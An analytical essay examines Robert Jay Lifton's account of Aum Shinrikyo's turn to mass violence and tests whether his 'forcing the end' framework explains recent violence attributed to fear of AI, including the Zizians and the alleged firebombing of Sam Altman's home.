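# Robert Jay Lifton's "Destroying the World to Save It" and the fear of violence over AI catastrophe

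## What did Lifton study, and what did he mean by "forcing the end"?

Robert Jay Lifton's *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999) is a study of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group whose members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Many groups have expected the world to end, and most of them have waited for it. Lifton, an American psychiatrist, wanted to know why Aum went from waiting to acting, a step he called "forcing the end". Since 2023, and more often since the attacks of 2026, commentators have warned that people who expect artificial intelligence to destroy humanity could take a similar step. Most of these commentators do not mention Lifton, though they explain the danger much as he explained Aum. Whether his explanation applies to people who fear AI depends largely on exactly what he was explaining.

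### Lifton's work before Aum

Lifton (1926–2025) had long studied people in extreme situations before he turned to Aum. As the journalist Douglas Martin recounts in *Robert Jay Lifton, Psychiatrist Drawn to Humanity’s Horrors, Dies at 99* (2025), the US Air Force sent him as a young psychiatrist to Japan, where he learned the language. He also spent six months in Korea, where he studied American prisoners of war whom the Chinese had put through "thought reform", better known as brainwashing. After leaving the Air Force in 1953, he heard in Hong Kong about more intense versions of the treatment. He concluded from interviews that it combined outside force with something close to religious exhortation. His 1961 book on the subject introduced the term "totalism", which he used for the rest of his career to describe an all-or-nothing belief system that controls its members' surroundings, language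 and sense of guilt.

In the 1960s Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima. He developed the idea of numbing, an inability or unwillingness to feel, to describe their response. In *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), he turned to the perpetrators of mass killing and examined how physicians could choose which prisoners in a concentration camp would die. He concluded that they had formed a second self for the purpose, a process he called doubling. He later found the same split in Ikuo Hayashi, a surgeon who belonged to Aum. The psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim, himself a Holocaust survivor, objected that so much empathy for killers might amount to forgiving them. Lifton replied that refusing to examine the human potential for evil would leave people less prepared for it.

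Lifton called his approach psychohistory, the use of psychology to explain historical events. His mentor Erik Erikson practiced it by writing psychological biographies of Luther and Gandhi, on the theory that a great individual changes history by solving for everyone a problem that he could not solve for himself alone. *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview published after Lifton's death, discusses how his method differed from Erikson's. Lifton chose a group of people who had shaped historical events or been affected by them, interviewed them one at a time, and looked for what he called "shared themes". He treated patterns that recurred across many individuals as evidence about the group as a whole.

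Lifton began research on Aum in 1995. According to a 1999 review in The Japan Times, he worked on the project for three years, interviewed ten former members in depth and relied heavily on published work for the rest. Ten former members are a small sample for claims about the thousands who joined, and scholars have disputed his conclusions. His method is also harder to apply to Aum because so much of what the group did came from its leader. Lifton keeps returning to the leader's psychology, which is closer to Erikson's approach than his description of shared themes would suggest. He himself said that ending the world was mainly the leader's idea, and that the followers embraced it.

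### Aum Shinrikyo from yoga class to nerve gas

The leader was Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto in 1955 and partially blind. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *オウム真理教* (2022), a chapter on Aum in the Japanese domestic intelligence service's terrorism handbook, describes him as an acupuncturist and seller of medicines who became absorbed in Buddhism and yoga. In February 1984 he founded a small group, Aum Shinsen no Kai. Lifton told the writer Lawrence Shainberg, in an interview for the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*, that Asahara had an unusual talent for yoga and that many of his first followers were professionals or young graduates who came to him for lessons. In 1986, after a trip to the Himalayas, Asahara announced that he had reached final enlightenment. The following year he renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo.

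Asahara worked hard to recruit educated people. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *オウム真理教とは* ("What is Aum Shinrikyo?"), an official history, records that he lectured at university festivals and stressed how well his doctrine agreed with science, which drew in science and engineering students in particular. He also spread a photograph that supposedly showed him levitating, and he appeared on television. Former members told Lifton about visions and about an energy they had never felt before or since. Asahara also attracted young people who felt crushed by Japanese schools and companies, both of which he criticized sharply. The agency counted about 11,400 members by March 1995. Lifton put membership at around 10,000 in Japan, of whom fewer than 3,000 were full-time devotees living in communes, and perhaps 30,000 in Russia.

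The killing had started by February 1989, when members strangled a man who wanted to leave. On 4 November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was exposing the group's illegal conduct, together with his wife and baby. Three months later Asahara and 24 other members stood for parliament and all lost, which he blamed on a conspiracy. In April 1990 he told senior members that ordinary salvation had failed and that the group would now follow "Vajrayana", his name for a doctrine that permitted killing.

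The agency treats the election defeat as the turning point after which Aum armed itself. Lifton distrusted this kind of story, in which a normal new religion goes bad once the outside world resists it. He thought Asahara had been megalomaniacal and paranoid from the beginning, and had broken down when he began to lose control of his surroundings. Aum had killed four people before the election, which gives Lifton's view some support. But those victims were a defector and a critic with his family, and a criminal gang might have committed similar murders. Aum began work on weapons that could kill thousands around the time of Asahara's April speech, so the election defeat does mark a real change of scale.

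Over the next few years members cultivated botulinum bacteria and made the nerve agents sarin and VX in a complex of buildings near Mount Fuji. In the summer of 1993 they twice spread anthrax from their premises in Tokyo, but the neighbours noticed only a bad smell. On the night of 27 June 1994, in Matsumoto, members used a heater and a large fan on a truck to blow sarin towards the living quarters of judges who they feared would rule against the group. The attack killed eight people and injured about 140.

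In January 1995 the press began to link Aum to its crimes, and Asahara came to expect a police raid. On the morning of 20 March five members boarded five trains on three subway lines that pass through Kasumigaseki, the government district. They punctured plastic bags of liquid sarin with sharpened umbrella tips. Police raided the complex two days later anyway, and arrested Asahara on 16 May. The Tokyo District Court sentenced him to death in 2004, and the sentence became final in 2006. Japan executed him and six other members on 6 July 2018, and six more on 26 July.

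Casualty figures for the subway attack vary with the date of the text. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, a count based on the victims who received payments under a relief law. Another victim died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness caused by the gas, bringing the death toll to 14. In February 2025, The Japan Times put the injured at more than 6,000. Older texts give fewer deaths, with 11 in Shainberg's introduction to his interview and 12 in the 1999 review of the book.

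By contrast, Lifton's estimate of the deaths Aum caused over its whole career is higher than the recorded count. In *No End Is Near for Mass Cult Violence*, an April 2000 article for the *Los Angeles Times*, he wrote that the group had killed about 100 people. The deaths in the agency's chronology add up to 30. He had told Shainberg that nobody quite knew the total and that many members were missing, so his 100 is best read as an upper guess.

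### Forcing the end

Lifton wrote that article just after the discovery of more than 900 bodies in Uganda, where a Christian group, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, had destroyed itself. In it, he explained "forcing the end", a phrase much older than his work. It originally described some ancient Jewish groups who believed that extreme chaos had to come before the Messiah. These groups took violent action in the hope that creating chaos would make the Messiah come sooner. Jewish tradition eventually judged this tendency heretical.

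Lifton took the phrase out of this setting and applied it to any group that takes extreme measures "to help make Armageddon happen". His definition doesn't require a Messiah, only an expected end of the world and violence meant to bring it on. He found the urge in Aum, in the Ugandan group and in Heaven's Gate, the Californian group whose members killed themselves in 1997. Aum mainly attacked outsiders, while the Ugandan group killed its own members, many of whom, Lifton noted, had resisted or were too young to choose. The killers in both groups expected to be saved. Aum's members trusted their spiritual exercises to protect them while nearly everyone else died, and the Ugandan believers thought the Virgin Mary would lift them to heaven that same day.

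This is a fairly loose use of the phrase. A group that kills its own members to reach heaven has ended its own time on earth, but it hasn't obviously done anything to end the world for everyone else. The Ugandan leader had also predicted that the world would end on 31 December 1999, and Lifton allowed that the failed prophecy and strains inside the group may have set off the deaths. Aum is the clearer case, and Lifton's book is based on it.

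A plan that Aum never carried out makes the idea clearer. Lifton told Shainberg that Asahara wanted seventy tons of sarin. The group bought a helicopter and sent a member to the United States to learn to fly it, so that they could release the gas over Tokyo in November 1995. Lifton thought this could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, even millions. Aum hoped that the massacre would set off a third world war and that the war would become Armageddon. The agency's history documents much of the practical side. It quotes Asahara telling followers that they had no choice but to pour seventy tons of sarin over Tokyo. It also describes the factory that members built to make the gas, which was almost finished by the end of 1994, and the Soviet-made military helicopter they imported to spray it.

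The motive is harder to establish. According to the agency's handbook, Asahara's aim was political. He wanted a religious state with himself as dictator, and resolved to eliminate everyone who stood in the way. In 1994 he gave his senior followers the titles of government ministers. If that was all he wanted, the seventy tons were meant for an insane coup, and "forcing the end" is the wrong name for it. Lifton's evidence for something more comes from interviews with former members, who had believed that they alone had a truth that would spread across the world after the third world war, and that they would be its leaders. The interviews are good evidence of what followers hoped for but weaker evidence of what Asahara intended, and he could easily have wanted both the war and the dictatorship.

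The subway attack is a poor example of "forcing the end", and Lifton described it inconsistently. In the 2000 article he called it an attempt to start World War III. In the interview he called it an improvised response to news of the coming raid, which is also the agency's view and the better-supported account.

### Expecting the end, wanting it, and acting to cause it

Lifton usually contrasted anticipating the end of the world with bringing it about. This contrast hides a further difference between people who merely expect the end and people who want it.

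Expecting the end means believing that it will happen. Lifton thought it was ordinary for people to imagine the world's end, and that such images were common in dreams and, since the Second World War, in Japanese popular media. Someone who expects the end may dread it or work hard to prevent it, as Lifton did in his decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons.

To want the end, a person must also believe that what comes afterwards will be better. Aum taught that bad karma had defiled the world so badly that only destruction could clean it. Several former members described to Lifton the same vision of great fires, cities breaking up and sliding into the sea, and a few Aum practitioners meditating in a quiet corner. The general name for this outlook is millennialism, the expectation of a sudden and total change to a perfected world, often after a catastrophe. Someone who sees the future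 this way has a reason to welcome the catastrophe, but may be content to wait for God or history to bring it about.

Acting to cause the end is different from expecting it or wanting it. Lifton said that most ordinary members of Aum knew nothing of the weapons or the plans for violence. They believed Asahara's prophecies for years, and many longed for the purified world he promised, but only a small circle made sarin. Even within that circle, purpose matters, because people who believe in the end of the world can kill for the same reasons as anyone else. The men who drove the truck to Matsumoto expected Armageddon, but they went there to stop judges from ruling against Aum.

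## How does belief in the end turn into killing, and is Lifton's account right?

Lifton answers with seven features that he found in Aum and used to define a narrow category, the "world-destroying cult". *Killing Fields*, a review of Lifton's book by Massimo Introvigne, an Italian scholar of new religions, lists them in Lifton's order, starting with the guru. They are easier to follow when reordered as steps by which an Aum member could go from believing that the world was about to end to believing that he should kill people.

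### The seven features in Aum

The process starts with the belief that a catastrophe will destroy the world so that a better one can replace it. In May 1987 Asahara predicted that nuclear war would break out between 1999 and 2003. At first, according to the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger's *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), he thought Aum could prevent the war if 30,000 people became renunciants, members who gave up their families, jobs and property to live in its communes. Later he taught that the war was certain and that the survivors would build a Buddhist kingdom called Shambhala. By 1992 he was telling university audiences that 90 percent of humanity would die.

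A prediction like this doesn't give anyone a reason to kill, but the drive to purify comes closer because it makes the coming deaths look deserved. Lifton understood Tibetan Buddhism to teach that people can always redeem themselves through good conduct, however bad their karma, but Asahara taught that only his followers could. His followers also had to keep purifying themselves, so they fasted, endured scalding or near-freezing baths, and bought his bath water to drink.

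Asahara decided who was pure. Lifton called this "totalized guruism", the principle that there is no deity beyond the guru. *Losing Reality* (Lifton, 2019) explains that Asahara alone counted as completely pure, so followers could purify themselves only by merging with him or becoming his "clones". One young man told Lifton about a vision in which he rose up a pyramid of human bodies to Asahara at the top and became him. A disciple who has merged with his guru has no separate conscience with which to judge an order. Lifton thought that guru and disciples also lost the ability to tell metaphor from reality, which he called desymbolization. Many religions speak of the end of the world as an image of spiritual change, but Aum planned for it as a real event.

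Aum used devices and drugs to reinforce its guru's authority. In a passage of his book reproduced in Apologetics Index's *Aum Shinrikyo*, Lifton describes a headset that supposedly transmitted Asahara's brainwaves to the wearer. Members paid a million yen a month to rent one. Aum also gave people LSD, and believers credited the resulting visions to Asahara's spiritual power. Lifton called this "extreme technocratic manipulation" and tied it to a claim of absolute scientific truth. Asahara once declared that "a religion which cannot be scientifically proven is fake", and Aum said that Kyoto University had tested his blood and found unique DNA. The lawyer Sakamoto had discovered that the university had done no such thing, and he was preparing to say so in public when Aum murdered him in 1989.

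The feature most directly tied to the act is "killing to heal", or altruistic murder, which means killing that the killer believes benefits the victim or the world. Asahara based his version on phowa, a Tibetan Buddhist practice that a person learns from a guru and uses at the moment of death to release consciousness through the top of the head, in the hope of moving closer to Buddhahood. Asahara extended phowa to cover violence, though Lifton wasn't sure whether anyone in the Tibetan tradition had ever done so. As Wessinger reconstructs Asahara's argument, someone who rejects the guru accumulates more bad karma every day he lives and will end up in hell. An enlightened guru can see this and can tell when the person would be better off dead. If the guru then orders the killing, he takes the bad karma on himself and the victim goes on to a higher world.

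Asahara admitted that ordinary people would call this murder, but said that to someone with true wisdom it was "a splendid poa", using the Japanese form of the word. On this reasoning, killing a worse enemy does him a bigger favour, and the same argument could justify killing a whole city as well as one defector. Lifton told Shainberg that not everyone in Aum believed it in such stark terms, but that Asahara pressed it harder as he became more unstable. Lifton pointed to a precedent in the Thugs of India, who strangled and robbed people in the belief that their victims would enter paradise.

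People can accept an argument like this and still be unable to hurt anyone. In Lifton's account, they overcome this inability through aggressive numbing, a shared loss of feeling that lets members of a group commit violence without scruple. Unlike the Hiroshima survivors he had studied, who went numb to what others had done to them, Aum's members went numb to their own actions. In 1994 a man who wanted to leave Aum and get married tried to climb out of a scalding bath. Tomomitsu Niimi, who ran the group's internal security, held him under until he passed out, and the man later died. "He had a lot of bad karma," Niimi told a shocked nurse. Her shock suggests that the numbing was far from complete, even among people who worked alongside the killers. Wessinger plausibly explains that the numbing spread as members went through painful exercises together and then forced them on the unwilling,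 gradually getting used to violence.

The last feature is the lure of ultimate weapons. Lifton had long written about "nuclearism", an exaggerated dependence on nuclear weapons that can turn into worship, and he saw it in Asahara, who was obsessed with Hiroshima. Aum members looked for a nuclear warhead in Russia, travelled to Zaire in search of the Ebola virus and mined for uranium in Australia. Lifton said that weapons capable of turning the old fantasy of the world's end into fact were a recent development. Aum's failures are also evidence that such weapons are hard to get. It found no warhead and no Ebola, and when it tested its botulinum powder on animals, none of them died.

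The features reinforce one another. A member who thinks the world is defiled has less reason to protect the people in it. If he has also let the guru decide what is right, he won't judge an order to kill by his own standards, and the doctrine of phowa gives him a reason to believe that the victims will benefit from being killed. With enough sarin, he can act on these beliefs by attacking a whole city.

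But Aum did not go through these steps in that order. The first death was an accident in late 1988, when a member named Majima died after others forced him into ice-cold water as a spiritual exercise. Fair Observer also treats this death as the start of Aum's turn to violence. Aum hid the death. Shuji Taguchi, a member who wanted to defect, might have told the police about it, so Asahara ordered his death and called it poa. Members strangled him in February 1989. Altruistic murder may therefore have begun as an excuse for silencing a witness. The excuse still matters because people who come to believe their own excuse will find the next killing easier.

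### How much Lifton could know

Lifton has better evidence for some of these steps than for others. Introvigne reports that, besides his ten in-depth interviews, Lifton had looser conversations with two more former members and one current member, and that he spoke no Japanese. Introvigne called this serious homework, but for Aum's history and beliefs he recommended *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* by Ian Reader, a scholar of religion who speaks Japanese. Meryll Dean's review of that study, *Take the cult out of Nippon culture*, credits Reader with unrivalled access to Aum's members and texts.

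Who Lifton interviewed matters as much as how many people he interviewed. Aum had kept secrets from its ordinary members, and one former member he met was going to the trial every day and learning things about the group he hadn't known. Someone like that can describe merging with the guru or dreaming of Armageddon, but can't say much about what it was like to decide to kill.

The trials are a better source for that. Ikuo Hayashi, the surgeon who released sarin on one of the trains, testified about the motives of those who developed the weapons: "We thought we could serve the world through our work for Asahara." Kenichi Hirose, who released it on another, said that "in the end, we were going to build a kingdom of Aum." Both statements fit Lifton's account well, though men on trial for murder have a reason to present themselves as idealists.

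Introvigne objected mainly to Lifton's definition of a cult. Lifton applied the word to any group that used methods resembling thought reform, had shifted from worshipping spiritual principles to worshipping its leader, and had leaders who exploited sincere seekers, usually for money or sex. Introvigne argued that the test about worship reflects a Western idea of what religion ought to be. In some respectable forms of Hindu devotion, worshipping the guru is the only way to enlightenment. He also thought the definition covered so many groups that society couldn't be on guard against them all. Lifton kept the definition, and in *Losing Reality* he extended "cultism" to political movements, including Maoism and Donald Trump's following, which strengthens the second objection.

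Introvigne had a much higher opinion of the seven features. He thought the category of world-destroying cults was the most useful part of the book because it shifts the argument from which groups are real religions, which he doubted anyone could settle, to which groups are likely to become violent. He also praised Lifton for leaving out the Branch Davidians, the Texan sect whose home federal agents besieged and attacked in 1993. Lifton described them as armed but not violent. A category that included every armed group expecting the end would have been of little use to anyone trying to prevent an attack.

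### Failing goals and hostile outsiders

The seven features describe Aum at its worst and explain less about how it got there. Reader's main point, as Introvigne presents it, is that Aum began in optimism. Between 1984 and 1988 it hoped for a general salvation, and it only later came to believe that a chosen few would survive a universal war.

Wessinger, who draws heavily on Reader, shows that Asahara's original plan was going badly. He wanted 30,000 renunciants and got about 1,200. Only 43 people became renunciants in 1991 and 1992 together, while a rival group with a similar leader claimed a million members. Asahara responded by moving the date of Armageddon from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995. This increased his followers' commitment, but he claimed to be a perfect Buddha who could not be wrong, so Armageddon had to arrive on time. Wessinger argues that his inner circle developed weapons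 to make sure it did.

Lifton thought Aum tried to force the end because it wanted to destroy a filthy world, whereas in Wessinger's account it needed to keep a prophecy from failing. *Violence and New Religious Movements*, an article comparing Aum with Peoples Temple, the group that died at Jonestown in Guyana in 1978, describes a mechanism similar to Wessinger's. It involves cognitive dissonance, the distress people feel when their beliefs and reality don't match. Believers who see that the predicted end hasn't come may conclude that they have to carry it out themselves.

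The dates don't fit either version well. By Wessinger's own chronology, Aum's scientists were working on weapons by 1990, when the predicted war was still at least nine years away, so no deadline was close or had already passed. Recruitment had certainly disappointed Asahara by then, and he had just suffered a humiliating election defeat, so failure may well have turned him against the outside world. The need to save a prophecy better explains why Aum was in such a hurry by 1994 than why it started working on weapons.

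Wessinger also argues that a group expecting catastrophe is likely to turn violent if its members feel persecuted by outsiders and fear that they are failing at the goal that matters most to them. Aum's members did feel persecuted. Reporters followed them to a retreat on a remote island and asked whether they were planning mass suicide, and residents of one village tried to block buses bringing members in. But parents had good reason to want their children back, as did neighbours to resent a group that hid its identity when it bought land. Aum's leaders reacted fiercely partly because any investigation might uncover the murders. The police mostly left the group alone, and Wessinger herself writes that this lack of scrutiny left Aum free to kill people and develop weapons. It is therefore hard to blame official pressure for much of what happened before 1995.

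Lifton's reply to accounts of this kind is that Asahara was megalomaniac from the start, but that doesn't explain the timing. Many religious leaders believe they are uniquely enlightened and never kill anyone. Wessinger also warns against relying only on a diagnosis of the leader, because no leader can become a dictator without willing followers. Her warning only partly applies to Lifton, since much of his account is about why followers wanted to merge with Asahara. Nor did Lifton think Asahara's character explained everything. He said it was hard to tell when Asahara had changed, and he placed the breakdown in the period when the group "came under siege", which is quite close to Wessinger's view.

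The two explanations still differ over how the violence could have been prevented. If Asahara's character was the main cause, the authorities needed to identify him early and stop him. If pressure on a failing group can make it violent, police and journalists also have to worry about provoking it.

### The police raid

The subway attack is the hardest event to explain by belief in the apocalypse. According to Wessinger, the police leaked to the press around 17 March 1995 that 2,000 officers would raid Aum's headquarters on the 20th. Aum had members in the Japanese military who could have warned it, and by the 19th journalists were waiting outside the complex. The attack the next morning hit hardest at Kasumigaseki station, close to the headquarters of the National Police Agency. Lifton himself called the attack improvised, and Aum's plan to start Armageddon was not due to be carried out for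 another eight months.

Asahara's behaviour in January is even harder to reconcile with a fixed determination to end the world. After a newspaper linked gas leaks at the complex to the Matsumoto attack, he ordered his followers to destroy their stock of sarin. They had sarin for the subway attack only because one of Aum's doctors had buried three pounds of a chemical needed to make it. Asahara was apparently willing to give up his best weapon, at least for a while, to keep the police away.

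Belief still mattered to the attack on the trains. Most criminals who hear that the police are coming run away or get rid of the evidence. Aum attacked thousands of strangers, which it could do because it had spent years preparing for Armageddon and teaching its members that the guru's orders were right whatever they involved. Lifton's features explain why Aum had nerve gas and why five men were willing to release it among commuters, though it was the raid that led them to do it that morning.

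Wessinger sorts violent groups by what drove them at the time. "Fragile" groups use violence to save a goal that seems to be slipping away, "revolutionary" groups set out to overthrow the existing order, and "assaulted" groups, such as the Branch Davidians, are attacked because outsiders think they are dangerous. Aum had revolutionary plans, but she classes it as fragile because it used its weapons to protect itself. Wessinger (2024) emphasises in *Why Study Millennialism Today?* that groups can move from one type to another as events unfold.

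In the same article she discusses people who expect a catastrophe and believe they can avert it, an outlook she calls "avertive apocalypticism". Some try to avert it by chanting or praying the rosary, while others kill. She counts the Nazis among those who kill, because they believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. Lifton's seven features don't describe this motive well. Someone who kills to avert a catastrophe may be as dangerous as Asahara, but he is trying to prevent the end rather than force it.

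### How often such belief leads to violence

Aum quickly became the standard example of what believers in the end of the world might do. *Spectres and shadows* (Reader, 2002) found that intelligence agencies' reports on the dangers of the year 2000, including the FBI's *Project Megiddo*, used Aum as a textbook case of millennial violence. Lifton encouraged this use. He closed his book with portraits of Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and Charles Manson's followers, and saw in all of them a "global subculture of apocalyptic violence". The Japan Times reviewer thought these broad psychological parallels were the book's chief strength and perhaps its greatest weakness (*an unnerving glance into the abyss*, 1999).

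The weakness of the comparison is that every group in it ended in killing or mass suicide. Lifton could learn what violent groups have in common, but not how many peaceful groups have the same features, and without that number nobody can say how dangerous the features are. In *Losing Reality* he wrote that violence like Aum's is "always possible in a group strongly focused on a world-ending narrative". That is true, but it would be true even if only one such group in ten thousand ever hurt anybody.

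Wessinger, whose study includes peaceful outcomes, is more careful. She lists features that worry her, several of which overlap with Lifton's, but says in capital letters that having many of them is not a prediction of violence. Some of her cases also count against the view that a guru is essential. The Montana Freemen, who wanted to overthrow the US government, had no single charismatic leader and were ready to fight, yet their 81-day standoff with the FBI in 1996 ended peacefully. Chen Tao, a group in Garland, Texas, expected a catastrophe and believed that devils possessed 90 percent of the people in East Asia. Its prophecy failed in 1998, and that episode also ended peacefully.

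## What violence has been linked to fear of AI, and did talk of doom cause it?

Commentators who warn that fear of AI could turn deadly usually point to the Zizians, a small group that police link to six deaths, and to Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom prosecutors accuse of firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Only Moreno-Gama appears to have chosen his target because of AI. The most recent reports on both cases describe charges rather than convictions, and the defendants dispute much of what prosecutors allege.

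### The Zizians

Outsiders call the people around Jack "Ziz" LaSota "Zizians," and the authorities describe LaSota as the group's apparent leader. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, was the first to die, in 2022, when members allegedly attacked Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. Prosecutors charged two other members, Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack. That December, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, in Pennsylvania. Lind died in a second attack in January 2025, and prosecutors charged another member, Maximilian Snyder, over it. Days later, on 20 January, Border Patrol agents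 stopped a car in Vermont. Prosecutors say Teresa Youngblut opened fire and agent David Maland died in the shootout. Another agent wounded Youngblut and killed her companion, Felix Bauckholt.

Two of the six dead were Zizians themselves, and a federal agent shot one of those two. News reports often reduce the deaths to six killings by a cult. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) refers to "a string of six homicides" linked to a loosely connected group.

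Early in 2026 seven members were in jail in three states, awaiting trial. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors have given notice they will seek the death penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seattle woman indicted murder US Border Patrol agent Vermont*. In June a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. "We don't have a smoking gun," he said, describing a case that investigators had built piece by piece, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. Zajko had earlier denied any role and suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. Early in the year, WHYY listed gun, drug, trespassing and obstruction charges against LaSota, but no murder charge. In November LaSota was preparing to represent herself in a federal gun case, according to Fenton's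 (2026) *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

The victims were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent who had stopped a car, and none of them built AI. The prosecutor in Pennsylvania stressed that Zajko had become estranged from her parents in the year she joined the group. In her court filings, Zajko wrote about a tyrannical regime and a murderous border patrol. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, nevertheless treats the group as an early case of violence over AI. Abrams writes that LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. LaSota may have held those opinions, but killing Curtis Lind, the landlord, did nothing to stop AI.

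A weaker link is possible. People who think the fate of the world depends on them may become more willing to use violence in any quarrel, including one with a landlord. Showing this would require evidence of how the Zizians reasoned before each attack, which the trials could provide. Without that evidence, the Zizians are poor evidence that believing advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity leads people to kill.

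### Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner was a founder of Stop AI, a protest group committed to nonviolence that had blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 the group announced that he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to its funds. He had also renounced nonviolence, and the member he attacked feared that he might get a weapon and use it against staff at AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and warned the police. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices, and Kirchner's friends could not find him.

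The only violence in those reports was against a fellow activist, in a dispute about money. Kirchner's colleagues feared he would also harm AI staff, and they knew him well and took that fear seriously. The people who reported him shared his belief that AI could kill everyone, and they went to the police to protect employees of the companies they were campaigning against.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

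The case against Moreno-Gama is much more direct. Three days after the attack, an FBI agent set it out in an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). The affidavit alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, the 20-year-old from Texas threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

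He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. He explained that he "must lead by example" because he was going to urge others to kill. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman, if he lived, to treat his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar text to people at his former college that day.

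He had held these views for some time. Before the attack, he said in an interview for the podcast *The Last Invention* that he believed AI would probably wipe out humanity, Abrams reports. He had also written online that the race to build AI was likely to lead to human extinction. No other case offers comparable evidence that belief in AI doom influenced an attacker's choice of target.

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) lists two federal charges, attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. California has brought eight state charges, two of them for attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*). Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. His public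 defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and told the Associated Press (2026) that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. At a hearing in July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

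Police have also considered whether he had help. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if she did help him, the account of one sick man acting alone would have to change.

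Illness and belief can both be part of the explanation. A psychotic person still gets the content of his fears from somewhere, and Moreno-Gama's fears closely matched arguments he could have read in a newspaper. Psychosis might explain why he acted when so many people with the same fears do not. The document counts against his lawyer's claim that he had no desire to harm anyone, though a court may still decide that he was too ill to be fully responsible.

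### Two shootings in the same week

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis. Gibson said the shots woke him at about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, he had supported a plan for a data center in his district. Residents there were protesting about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood.

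If the note reflects the shooter's motive, the shooting was over AI infrastructure and had nothing to do with extinction. Someone who believed AI would kill everyone would have little reason to single out an Indianapolis councilman. Anger about what a large industrial building will do to one's neighborhood is enough to explain the shooting, and people have long fought over such buildings.

It is less clear whether the second incident at Altman's property had anything to do with AI. On 12 April San Francisco police arrested two people after someone allegedly fired a shot towards it. Police held them on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly and isn't evidence of what either of them thought of AI. The shot came two days after the firebomb, but the timing alone isn't enough reason to count it as an anti-AI attack.

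### The argument that apocalyptic talk radicalizes

To explain Moreno-Gama and the Zizians, Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts against whatever threatens them. They may also decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares them with the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to justify brutality and give its followers a sense of urgency, and with far-right accelerationists, who attack people and infrastructure to hasten the system's collapse. Her closest precedent is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and argued that modern technology had to be destroyed before it led to disaster.

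She writes that industry leaders have often led the talk of doom, and she doesn't mainly blame activists for it. Her examples include Elon Musk, who called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Altman himself, who told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. She also mentions the investor Peter Thiel, who lectured in 2025 about a coming Antichrist opposed to technology, and a post in which Anthropic called for slower AI development so that humans would not lose control. She thinks ordinary citizens are understandably alarmed when the people building a technology say such things about it.

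Some survey evidence supports a connection. Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is relevant but falls well short of establishing her conclusion. Fear of technology includes fear for one's job or privacy as well as fear of extinction, and telling a pollster that violence is sometimes justified is very different from preparing an attack. The association also can't show that the fear came first or caused the support for violence, because people who already distrust institutions may be more inclined both to fear technology and to approve of violence.

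Abrams wants companies to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism", and wants the discussion to be based on "facts and not fear". That works well if the frightening claims are exaggerated, but if a researcher sincerely believes that AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, even a sober, factual statement of that belief is terrifying. Abrams's own examples show how hard the line is to draw. Altman's remark to the Senate was fairly mild, and she includes Anthropic's call for a slowdown as apocalyptic talk even though she quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a model of the realistic tone she wants.

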